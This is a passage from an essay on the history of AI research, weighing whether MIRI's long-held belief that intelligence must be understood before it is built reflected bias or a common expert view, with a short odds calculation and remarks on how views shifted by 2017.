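Garfinkel thought Yudkowsky's picture of a few programmers in a basement drew heavily on the AI research of the time, in which people made progress by writing better programs. If so, some of the framing came from the experts. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* describes with regret how most AI researchers gave up their predecessors' effort to develop a working theory of thought. McCarthy's view that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs belongs to that earlier tradition, as does the similar faith many people expressed at the 2009 AGI conference.

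The belief that people must understand intelligence before they can build it was therefore both a framing and a common expert opinion, which makes it weaker evidence that MIRI had an unusual bias. Suppose that 80% of people with the suspected bias would express this belief. If only 20% of other informed sceptics would, hearing someone express it multiplies the odds of bias by 4. If half of them would, it multiplies the odds by 1.6, which is only slightly higher than the factor for doubt alone.

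Both explanations can also apply to the same person at different times. A young researcher in the 1990s might have picked up the belief from respectable textbooks, then used it for twenty years to decide which results mattered. Shared doubt would explain how she acquired the belief, and framing would explain how it affected her later judgement. The belief would have been reasonable when she formed it, but she would have needed to reconsider it as networks that nobody understood began to succeed.

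Many experts did reconsider, or had never held the belief. By 2017 LeCun was openly defending the practice of building things first and explaining them later. MIRI reconsidered how soon AGI might arrive and how many breakthroughs it would take, but kept looking for a kind of AI that people could understand from the start. By then it could no longer rely on the field's old reasons for wanting a theory, and it gave safety as its reason instead.
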